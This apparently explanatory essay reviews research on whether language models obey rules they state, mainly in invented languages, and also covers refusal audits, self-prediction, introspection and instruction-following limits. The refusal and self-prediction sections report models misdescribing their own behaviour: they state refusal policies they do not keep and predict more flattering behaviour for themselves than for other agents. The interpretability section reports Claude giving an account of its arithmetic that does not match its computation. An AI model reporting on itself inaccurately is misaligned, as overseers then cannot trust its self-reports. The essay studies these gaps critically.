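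The ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better on languages with borrowed words than on those with invented words. They averaged a chrF++ score of 21.3 out of 100 with borrowed words and 9.2 with invented words when translating from English, and 35.2 and 14.5 when translating into English.

Borrowed words can raise an overlap score even if a model just copies the English sentence. The advantage remained when Jeong and colleagues also subtracted the score for copying. For the languages with invented words, the open-weight models' translations from English scored 1.8 points below the English sentence left untranslated.

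In two example translations, one small model came closer to correct Interlingua than to correct Klingon. The correct Interlingua for "This country is small" is *Iste pais es parve*, and the model wrote *Esta landa es petite*, which is wrong but recognizably close. The correct Klingon for "A woman is reading" is *laDtaH be'*, but the model wrote *nuqneH*, a well-known Klingon greeting.

Jeong and colleagues then gave two models dictionary entries for the words in each conlang sentence. For Qwen3.5-9B, the entries added an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabulary and 5.1 for those with borrowed vocabulary. OLMo-2-13B also gained more when the vocabulary was invented. Since the prompt still contained no grammar, the improvement came from knowing the words.

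A good score in Interlingua is therefore weak evidence that a model follows Interlingua's rules, particularly when the score measures overlap. A good score in Klingon wouldn't be conclusive either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both translated the sentence about the woman correctly, but they may have learned Klingon from their training data. Using random or enciphered words removes both advantages.

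### Unusual rules without examples

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that models do use stated rules. "Stochastic parrot" is a popular term for a system that produces fluent text from statistical patterns without grasping its meaning. They tested a strong version of this idea, that surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together can explain everything a model writes. They gave the models descriptions of fictional languages whose rules conflict with such patterns, but no sample sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3, the last with and without its reasoning mode.

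One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one version, the prompt listed the pairs, but the model had to write an ordinary English story. In another, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language. The rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output in the first case and 57% in the second, so the model wasn't merely repeating letters from its prompt. However, the language had no real grammar, and a meaningless string of the listed pairs would also have scored well.

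Another set of tasks required a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with *-qw*. When Zimmerman and colleagues added that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, every model chose less similar pairs. The models thus responded to an abstract instruction, against the usual habits of English, but they also produced fewer correctly marked verbs.

The translation tasks come closest to a full grammar. One had about 15 requirements, including a change of tense endings:

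| Tense | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | *-qw* | *-jx* |
| Present | *-jx* | *-kz* |
| Future | *-kz* | *-qw* |

A model that copied *-qw* from a past-tense verb would move the event into the future. All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. That is a low standard, because an answer that copied the old endings could also meet it, for the same reason that *Vasini* scores well against *Vasine*.

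A harder task ruled out copying, because its correct answers were mainly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the closest match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for both OLMo-2 and Llama-3. Qwen3 with reasoning also occasionally matched the correct answer exactly in the translation tasks, which is very hard to explain by surface patterns alone.

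These results are good evidence against the strong parrot theory, since refuting it takes only some outputs that surface patterns can't explain. They don't show that the models followed the rules throughout. Zimmerman and colleagues count movement in the predicted direction as success, even when the execution is imperfect, and they noticed that some outputs began well and then collapsed into repetition. The models could form an abstraction from a written rule and still break the rule in much of their output.

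GPT-5's scores on the synchronous grammars are stronger evidence of reliable rule use. With 117 rules and a vocabulary of random words, it translated 98% of the sentences exactly. A ConlangCrafter sketch has a dictionary of about the same size, yet o3 accepted only about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations with the full system. The models and scoring differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that vocabulary size is not the main obstacle. The synchronous grammars had no vague prose to interpret and no rules like Ejective Displacement, which makes word order depend on spelling.

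## Models that state a rule and act on another

Researchers have found similar gaps between stated and followed rules outside invented languages, when models describe what they refuse, define a rhyme scheme or judge an English sentence. In most of the experiments below, the model states a rule in one conversation and acts in another, where it cannot look the rule up. ConlangCrafter, by contrast, puts the grammar in the prompt while the model translates.

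### Asking models what they refuse

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training rarely produces a set of rules that anyone can inspect. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, April 2026) compared what four models said they would refuse with what they did refuse. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Only o4-mini was a reasoning model, and all four were old by the end of 2026.

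Mittal divided harmful or sensitive requests into 45 categories, such as copyright infringement and unauthorized legal advice. For each category, the model had to state what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether framing (such as presenting the request as fiction or as professional work) makes a difference, and what its policy is in one sentence. Mittal warned the model in the prompt that its answers would be tested. A judge model then sorted each stated policy into one of four types.

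| Type | Stated policy | As a rule about any request *x* in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Refuse everything, without exceptions | refuse(*x*) |
| Conditional | Refuse unless a named condition holds, such as an educational purpose | if condition(*x*), comply(*x*); if not, refuse(*x*) |
| Adaptive | Both the condition and the framing matter | if condition(*x*) and framing(*x*), comply(*x*) |
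| Opaque | Too vague to test, or no policy given | none |

Mittal calls the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, external to the four audited models, although it is one of them. The overlap probably did little harm, because a second judge, GPT-4o, chose the same type for 156 of the 180 policies, and 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini.

The models then received test requests in new conversations that did not contain their policies. The most important set was SORRY-Bench, with 450 requests that a cautious model might refuse and 9,000 rewordings of them, including slang, misspelled and translated versions. A program searched each response for 48 refusal phrases, and the judge model decided unclear cases.

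Each stated policy predicts a response. An absolute policy predicts a refusal every time. The other two types also predict refusals on SORRY-Bench, because its requests don't mention the conditions or framing that would permit an answer. Mittal's Symbolic-Neural Consistency Score, or SNCS, is the share of predictions that come true for a model *m* and a category *c*:

SNCS(*m*, *c*) = (requests where the prediction matches the response) / (requests for which the policy makes a prediction)

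For example, GPT-4.1 stated that it would refuse all requests involving threats and intimidation. It refused 72 of 207, for a score of 0.348. Requests for which a policy makes no prediction are excluded from the score. A model's overall score is its average over all categories with a testable policy.

| Model | Absolute policies | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Score on absolute policies | Overall score |
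|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.777 | 0.800 |

Mittal sorts the 14,072 violations into three types. In 82% of the violations, a model with an absolute policy complied anyway. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a post promoting a religion. In a "conditional leak", a model complies even though its stated condition is not met. Llama's stated policy required evidence of permission or a fair-use claim before reproducing copyrighted text, but the model supplied song lyrics without either. In a "frame mismatch", a model breaks an adaptive policy. GPT-4.1's stated policy allowed legal advice only in a hypothetical, fictional or academic setting, but the model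 drafted a real contract.

In the religious example, the stated rule looks like the mistake, because writing such a post is harmless in most contexts and the model had no obvious reason to say it would refuse. Mittal acknowledges that the five questions may lead models to state stricter policies than they otherwise would. As with an invented language, a mismatch does not by itself show whether the stated rule or the model's output should change.

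### What the consistency score measures

All three types of policy predict refusals on SORRY-Bench, where all the violations occur, so the score is close to a plain refusal rate. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score with any testable policy. O4-mini refused 94% of the original requests and 75% of the rewordings, so its high score may reflect frequent refusals more than accurate self-description. It also failed to give a testable policy in 13 categories, including one where it answered only that it couldn't share that.

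GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama also seems to come largely from the scoring. The published totals suggest that Mittal tested adaptive policies on only about ten requests per category, in their original wording, but tested the other policies on about 200. At ten requests each, GPT-4.1's score of 0.636 on its 32 adaptive policies would mean about 116 violations, close to the reported 113 or so. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of the rewordings, so leaving out the rewordings would help its score a great deal. On absolute policies alone, it scored 0.324, not far above the other two models' 0.264 and 0.214.

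The keyword search may have exaggerated the violations. Mittal's examples of refusal phrases are all in English, and if the other phrases are too, a long refusal in Chinese would count as compliance. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the three models without reasoning complied with 33% to 44% of the original English requests.

The audit's method would work well for invented grammars because it turns a prose rule into a prediction and leaves out cases that the rule does not settle. Its scores are less relevant. A refusal policy is the model's description of habits it acquired in training, and that description was not in the prompt when the model answered the test requests. An invented grammar has no earlier habits to describe, and it normally stays in the prompt. The audit therefore shows that models describe their own habits badly, but not that they fail to follow rules in the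 prompt.

### Newer models and the reverse case

Newer models don't seem to describe themselves much better. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when the user disagreed. When the models had only a description of the situation, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured behaviour.

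Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28, and using the average of what other models said about themselves gave 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of AI assistants, biased in the models' own favour, as the models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

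Something similar may happen with grammars. When Alper and colleagues' system mistranslated "The big dog is sleeping", its explanation relied on a generalization about languages with strong vowel harmony that was wrong for this language. One example can't show how common this is, and the experiments on self-prediction did not involve languages.

A model can also follow a rule that it cannot state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The training prompts never mentioned the rule. Agarwal trained a second version by rewarding it for leaving the ingredients out. Before training, the model omitted all five from 4% of dishes. Afterwards, both versions omitted them from about 90%. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would avoid,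 it named an average of 0.16 of the five after training on the recipes and 0.07 after training with the reward, down from 0.48 before training.

Agarwal also reports that the model could predict which ingredients it would use with 87.8% accuracy, which would mean that it had lost only the ability to list them. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because the model avoided garlic in only 19% of the recipes used for that comparison, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes. The figure apparently comes from a different model or prompt, so it is weak evidence about the trained models. The main result is enough to show that a model can state a rule without following it or follow one without stating it. This suggests that an invented language's sample sentences may contain regularities that its written grammar omits.

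### Defining a concept and failing to use it

The refusal audit required a model to know something about itself. Models also have trouble applying definitions, such as that of "haiku", which require no self-knowledge. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names the problem after Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then fails to produce a rhyme, but when asked, recognizes that the words don't rhyme.

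The formal definition of potemkin understanding starts from how people misunderstand concepts. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. For example, asking for a definition of a haiku exposes the mistake of someone who thinks its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. A model has potemkin understanding if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone, but *f* and *f*\* differ somewhere else. A model's misunderstandings don't have to follow the human pattern, so it can answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept.

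Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit a concept. The potemkin rate measures failure on these tasks when the model had defined the concept correctly.

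| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the results look worse, and it halves all the rates to undo the doubling. But according to the paper, they doubled only the classification rates, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is too low.

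The post's other objections are stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tests, and students do memorize definitions that they can't apply. If people also fail such tests often, being able to define a concept doesn't show that they understand it either. The paper replies that many of the models' errors are ones that a person who understood the concept would not make, and gives examples. In a further analysis, requiring a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept improved its later answers only modestly. Neither reply shows how people would do on the same tests. The post also calls it odd that the examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, though behavioural scientists labelled them.

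The objections mainly affect the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do. They matter less for invented grammars, where the question is whether a model can apply a rule it has stated correctly. A 40% failure rate suggests that models often can't, regardless of how well people would do.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to what happens in a language sketch. The model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query, so the test compares the model only with itself. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average across nine models. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

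A model that is consistent with itself can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed the editing task more often, 52% of the time compared with 36%. Similarly, approval by ConlangCrafter's critic doesn't guarantee that the output is correct.

The potemkin rates don't predict how often a model will break an invented grammar. A model may recall a definition of "haiku" without being able to use it, because such definitions are common in training data, but it can't have memorized a rule that it has only just invented.

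Conflicts can also arise without a definition. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models moral questions from within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. Up to 78% of pairs conflicted, depending on the school and the scenario, but these percentages are based on only three pairs per model in each scenario. The translation into logic would suit invented grammars because it can reveal conflicts between general rules, like the ones that left ConlangCrafter's verb "know" without a possible negative. The contradiction rates are a poor guide to invented grammars, since a moral principle leaves much more room for interpretation than a rule about word order.

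### Reporting knowledge of grammar

Linguists often ask speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable, assuming that the answer reflects the rules they use when they talk. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether this assumption holds for models by comparing two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers.

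The direct way uses probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, and one that has learned English agreement should find "The dogs sleep" more probable than "The dogs sleeps". For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, the preference is

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

which is positive if the model finds *S*₁ more probable. The other way is to ask the model, for example, which is the better English sentence. This gives a second measure, ΔMeta, based on the probabilities of the two possible answers. Song and colleagues used 1,048 sentence pairs, eight ways of asking, and 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters.

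Most models were accurate by both measures, but the two agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.25. If each measure identified the right sentence in 90% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but kappa would be 0 because accuracy alone would account for all the agreement. A kappa of 0.25 means that the mistakes coincide somewhat more often than unrelated mistakes would, but still fall mostly on different pairs.

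Song and colleagues then tested whether models have special access to their own knowledge. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers matched both about equally well, and their correlation with the model's own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The answers contained information about English grammar, but the model apparently didn't get it by inspecting the knowledge it uses to write.

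An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), reported that models can introspect. According to Song and colleagues, it found that models trained to predict properties of their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues suggest that the training itself, or differences between the models, could explain this. Even the trained models failed on some properties of longer responses. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model may predict itself by simulating its answer internally, which would be hard for a long answer. If so, a prediction about a single word ending is more likely to be right than one about a whole story. Song and colleagues could only test models whose probabilities were available, so they allow that larger, closed models might introspect.

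The distinction between producing a sentence and judging one matters for invented languages. ConlangCrafter's translator produces sentences, and its critic judges them. If the two make errors on different sentences, the critic can catch some of the translator's mistakes even when both are the same model. Song and colleagues also found that models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked for a judgment than when the probabilities they assigned to sentences were compared, while smaller models did worse when asked. That would fit ConlangCrafter's results, in which the gain for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was not significant, but this is only a guess because the system has many other parts.

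The lack of introspection matters less for an invented language than for English. The model has never seen the invented language before, but it can consult the written rules to judge a sentence. For English, it has to report on knowledge that it learned from an enormous amount of text and that is not in the prompt.

### Descriptions that work as instructions

Sometimes a model's description does match its behaviour. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, new words and then asked it what they meant. A model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. For each new word, they added an embedding and adjusted only its numbers until a request for "a [new word] answer" produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence or flattery. Each word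 had 2,100 training examples, none of which described its meaning.

To test the model's explanation of a word, they removed the word from the request and put the explanation in its place. If the explanation is right, it should have the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation, and score it as

(score with the explanation − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

so that 0% means no effect and 100% means as much of the quality as in the training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers normally had 42.9 sentences on average, and the training examples for the one-sentence word had 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for this word. Asking for "a statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, which closes 86% of the gap.

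| Meaning taught | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, which is good evidence that a model can sometimes describe a pattern it learned only from examples. The Llama model, by contrast, learned to avoid five ingredients but couldn't list them. But Gemma only answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a description phrased as an instruction.

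This matters most for the word that made Gemma use "like" often. Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary" and "lone", which don't explain the behaviour. The long description did mention using "like", but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked this up from Gemma's use of "like" in its answers. If so, even the modest 32% partly reflects Gemma's behaviour rather than its description of that behaviour. Gemma may have produced the odd synonyms because the word's embedding began as a copy of the one for "single".

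A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The word for wrong answers was trained on examples with factual or other errors, but its description listed random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences. The description scored 127% because following it made the answers more wrong than the training examples. The test measures whether a description has the right effect on one quality, and different instructions can have the same effect.

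In an early experiment with the one-sentence word, Gemma was asked for ten synonyms. It replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which was made up, and included "lack" in its list. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini models also gave shorter answers. A false explanation therefore does not prove that the rest of a model's answer is wrong.

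The same test could be run on an invented grammar by giving a model the written rules in a new conversation, without any sample sentences, and checking whether its sentences follow the same patterns as the original ones. If the rules put the verb first but the original samples follow English order, the new sentences should differ from them in word order. The pass mark would have to be stricter than for flattery, because an answer can be mostly flattering but a single wrong ending makes a sentence ungrammatical. Closing 83% of a gap in style is therefore not comparable to obeying 83% of the rules.

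It is also unclear when models can describe a rule this well, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research. The post raises the question of whether success is less likely when a pattern depends less on particular words. Word order and vowel harmony are patterns of this kind.

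## Why stated rules and generated text come apart

Five explanations could account for these contradictions: nothing forces the output to follow the written grammar, familiar languages bias the output toward common patterns, small errors accumulate, models explain away conflicts instead of fixing them, and prompts require more rules than a model can follow. Several may apply to the same faulty sentence, but they predict different errors, so the experiments can help distinguish them.

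### Nothing enforces the grammar

A grammar in a prompt can make correct sentences more likely, but nothing rejects incorrect ones. A program that enforced the toy language's rules would reject *Lume nemika sero* at the first word because it is not a verb. A language model has to predict the verb anew in every sentence, so it can get one sentence right and the next one wrong.

If this is what goes wrong, a model should keep a rule in some places and break it in others. It should break the rule more often in long texts, where the rule becomes a smaller and more distant part of what the model has to take into account. Two studies support these predictions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B an exact procedure for deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive: assume that they are, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first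 counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models had to write 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a constraint, and none produced more than 40 correct ones.

The models' mistakes were not simply a failure to remember the prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on recalling facts from a long invented text and on obeying many rules at once. All five answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of text, but almost no response obeyed every rule when there were 80. ConlangCrafter's published sketch fills only seven pages, so a model should be able to find a rule in it when asked. But during translation, the model has to apply the right rule at the right word without a question that names it.

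This may be why reminders work. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys research on how models handle a growing number of instructions. In one study of long dialogues, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share that models followed by an average of 22 percentage points. In another, repeating an instruction often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

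However, distance from the rule can't be the whole problem, because in ConlangCrafter's published language, the list of sample words right after the vowel harmony rules already breaks them. The lack of built-in enforcement is also too broad an explanation, since GPT-5 had none when it translated 98% of Petty and colleagues' sentences exactly with a grammar of 117 rules. The lack of enforcement makes errors possible, but it does not predict which rules a model will break.

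### Familiar languages pull the output toward common patterns

A model learns from text in existing languages, much of it English, and tends to reproduce the patterns common in that text. When an invented grammar requires a rare pattern, this tendency makes the model more likely to break the rule. Its errors should therefore resemble English or patterns common in many languages, and it should break unusual rules more often than familiar ones that are no harder to apply.

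Taguchi and Sproat tested this with 45 English sentences and nine sets of grammatical features. Eight sets were loosely based on real languages such as Welsh and Fijian, and one was a deliberately odd combination. Six models had to rearrange the English words and add grammatical labels, so the test required no invented vocabulary. The models made more word-order errors when the order was rare among the world's languages, but the correlation was only 0.29, so rarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in errors.

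Three of the models made no word-order errors with the Welsh and Arabic feature sets, both of which put the verb first, so the models were not simply falling back on English. But Taguchi and Sproat warn that translations made by modifying English step by step tend to keep its helper verbs, such as the "do" in "do not see". In languages with few endings, the models also sometimes left English endings on nouns and verbs that should have had none. A final review with a summary of the grammar and four worked examples cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error score from 54 to 15, but GPT-5-mini's hardly changed.

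*Absurd World* (2026) cites studies in which training models to follow instructions improved compliance, except when an instruction contradicted a dominant pattern in the training data. Zimmerman and colleagues, whose models did respond to very unusual rules, suggest that the difficulty may lie less in knowing a rule than in controlling whether the rule or ordinary usage determines the next word.

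The faulty words in ConlangCrafter's published language may show this pull. The language's vowels include five ordinary letters and four special phonetic symbols, *ɪ*, *ʊ*, *ɛ* and *ɔ*. Thirteen dictionary words break the vowel rules, and none has a special symbol that is clearly the mistake. For example, *kʼi* has an ordinary *i* where it should have *ɪ*. Thirteen words are too few to prove much, and the language has slightly more ordinary vowels than special ones.

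The temperature experiment by Alper and colleagues is evidence against familiar patterns being the main cause of the errors. If such patterns usually made a wrong form the most likely choice, lowering the temperature should have caused more errors. Instead, consistency was highest at the lowest temperature. Many of the errors therefore seem to have come from sampling less likely tokens. This inference is not conclusive, because temperature also affected the sketches. The languages from the lowest setting were less varied, which may have made them easier to use.

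### Small slips multiply across rules

A sentence is correct only if it obeys every rule that applies to it. If *n* rules apply and a model follows each one independently with probability *p*, the sentence is correct with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of keeping each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 94% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 89% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

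If a sentence must follow ten rules and a model follows each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, about 54% of its sentences will break no rules. At 89% per rule, the figure is about 31%. These are close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency rates of 54% with ConlangCrafter's full system and 32% with a single prompt. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often the model followed each rule, and real errors are not independent. But a model could follow nearly every rule and still get almost half its sentences wrong, and an improvement of five percentage points per rule could account for the full system's entire advantage.

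Ten is a realistic number of requirements for one sentence. To translate "The big dog is sleeping" into the published language, a model has to find three words, put the verb first, choose the right prefix, match the prefix's vowel to the verb, put the adjective after "dog" and leave number and case out of the gloss. Those are already eight requirements. The total number of rules in the sketch matters less, since most of them don't apply to a given sentence. This helps explain how GPT-5 could do so well with 117 rules, many of which were dictionary entries.

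Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the effect with requirements that a program could check, such as using an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a letter. Given eight requirements at once, 15 models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Within a model, failures on different requirements were nearly uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.07). The main exceptions were requirements that depended on the same feature of the text. Two that depended on the number of sentences had a correlation of 0.50, because one wrong count broke both. Invented grammars have many rules that depend on the same feature, so a model that misses the ejective in *jɔkʼɔ* "dog" is likely to misplace every adjective that goes with it.

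Even with weak correlations, multiplying an average can badly underestimate how often a model meets every requirement. Eight requirements at 41% each would give a success rate of 0.08%, about seventy times lower than the rate Vasileva observed, probably because the average combines strong and weak models. GPT-5.5 met 80% of all requirements and Kimi K2.6 only 16%, so most of the complete successes came from the strong models. Mixing easy and hard sentences would have the same effect. If a model followed each of ten rules 99% of the time in half its sentences and 89% of the time in the other half, the average would be 94%, but 61% of the sentences would be correct, rather than the 54% obtained by multiplying the average.

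Success at one step can also make the next one easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to work out how to communicate in order to cut the right wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If each cut were independent, they would succeed at five cuts 31% of the time, but they managed 52%, because a team that had completed one cut could reuse its method. A model that has settled on a word order may likewise keep it for a whole text, whether it is right or wrong.

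Adding rules also makes each one harder to follow. In Eliav's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its responses when given ten rules. If each rule had stayed as easy to follow, it would have obeyed every rule in 77% of responses with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 24% and zero, even though the added rules only required or banned particular words. Vasileva found that each extra requirement reduced the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. Compliance fell fastest for requirements that a model had to track throughout the response, such as a word count. Vowel harmony is probably one of these, because it applies to every word.

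Kutomanov's own experiment is closer to looking words up in a dictionary. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only about half as many rules when every word needed replacing. Even at 95% accuracy per word, 40% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one error if errors were independent. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its limit is weak evidence about current models.

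A model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. Vasileva let models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any attempt met all the requirements. This raised success rates by 22 to 24 points at most, whereas independent attempts would have raised them by more than 50. The gap suggests that a fixed habit or a misreading, rather than chance, causes some of the errors.

### Excuses instead of repairs

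When a word breaks a rule, a model can respell the word, change the rule or declare an exception. Declaring an exception is easiest because the model can do it without revising anything it has already written. If models prefer this option, exceptions should appear exactly where a word already breaks a rule, and the word should stay unchanged.

The notes on *kʼaⁿda* "sleep" and *ᵑɡaja* "river" in ConlangCrafter's dictionary fit this description. So does the new rule that supposedly prevented "big" from standing beside "dog". Vasileva observed a similar preference in tests that no response could pass. Some combined a ban on a letter with a required word containing it, such as a ban on *e* with "telephone". The models included the required words 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. They kept the specific word and broke the general rule, as happened with *kʼaⁿda*. Unlike Vasileva's models,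 the inventor of a language can avoid the conflict by choosing another word.

ConlangCrafter's design may encourage exceptions to the stated rules. Under the prompt for merging its two drafts of the grammar, the model must amend contradictions but also include all the information and examples from both. A translator can list new words and new rules, but the output format has no place to report an error in the sketch. Neither restriction explains *kʼaⁿda*. That word does not appear in the grammar, so the model was free to respell it.

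Excuses can explain only some of the remaining conflicts. Eleven of the thirteen faulty dictionary words have no label or excuse, so the model probably did not detect most of the problems. To measure the preference directly, researchers would have to show a model many conflicts and count how often it respelled the word, changed the rule or added an exception.

### What a model's explanation shows about its computation

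A model's excuse for breaking a rule can look like an account of how it chose the form. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic showed that such accounts can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by following its internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognizable. One pathway estimated the sum. Another worked out the last digit, using features that acted like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

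The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, and it can reproduce one without having used the method. A model that cites vowel harmony to explain its word order may be doing the same, so its explanation is weak evidence of how it produced the sentence.

The finding doesn't show why a sentence breaks a rule, because Claude's answer was correct, and so was the method it described. A model could likewise put every verb first without any internal step resembling "the verb comes first". The grammar is also in the prompt, where it can affect the translation, whereas Claude described the schoolbook method only after answering. When a model writes out its reasoning first, that text also becomes input to the answer. To learn whether a stated rule contributed to a particular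 word, researchers would have to trace a translation in the same way, or change the rule and see whether the word changes.

### Requests for completeness and novelty

People who ask for an invented language usually want a rich and original one. Alper and colleagues ask for unusual features twice in their prompts for the grammar alone, and also ask for extra sections on anything missing. Each new rule has to agree with all the earlier ones, and *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules make 45 pairs and thirty make 435.

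If this explanation is right, plainer and shorter sketches should contain fewer contradictions. The best evidence is that random features lowered ConlangCrafter's consistency from 0.59 to 0.43 at the same temperature. Ejective Displacement, the published language's most original rule, also led to several of its faults. But vowel harmony, which is common in real languages, led to more faults, so the number of connected rules may matter more than their novelty.

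The single-prompt baseline is harder to explain this way. Its prompt did not request anything unusual, yet its translations were less consistent than those made in separate steps with prompts that did. Dividing the work into steps may have compensated for the harder language. Taguchi and Sproat also switched to changing one feature at a time after models struggled with a single long prompt. In programming, *SWE-IF* (2025) similarly found that models followed more instructions when they received them over several turns than all at once.

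Nobody has tested the wording of the requests separately. A simple experiment would be to run ConlangCrafter twice with the same model, temperature and features, omitting the requests for surprises and missing points the second time. If consistency rose, the instructions would be at least part of the cause.

### Ordinary drafting errors

A competing view is that these inconsistencies need no special explanation. People who invent languages also forget rules, leave old forms in their dictionaries and write examples that don't match their grammar. Alper and colleagues note that these people may spend years or even decades on a language. Black approved a faulty phrase even in a language as small as Glorp.

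Experts make such slips too. A careful paper by Taguchi and Sproat introduces a sample language as having object-verb-subject order, but its example sentence contradicts this by putting the subject before the verb. The results section lists the order as object-subject-verb, which matches the example.

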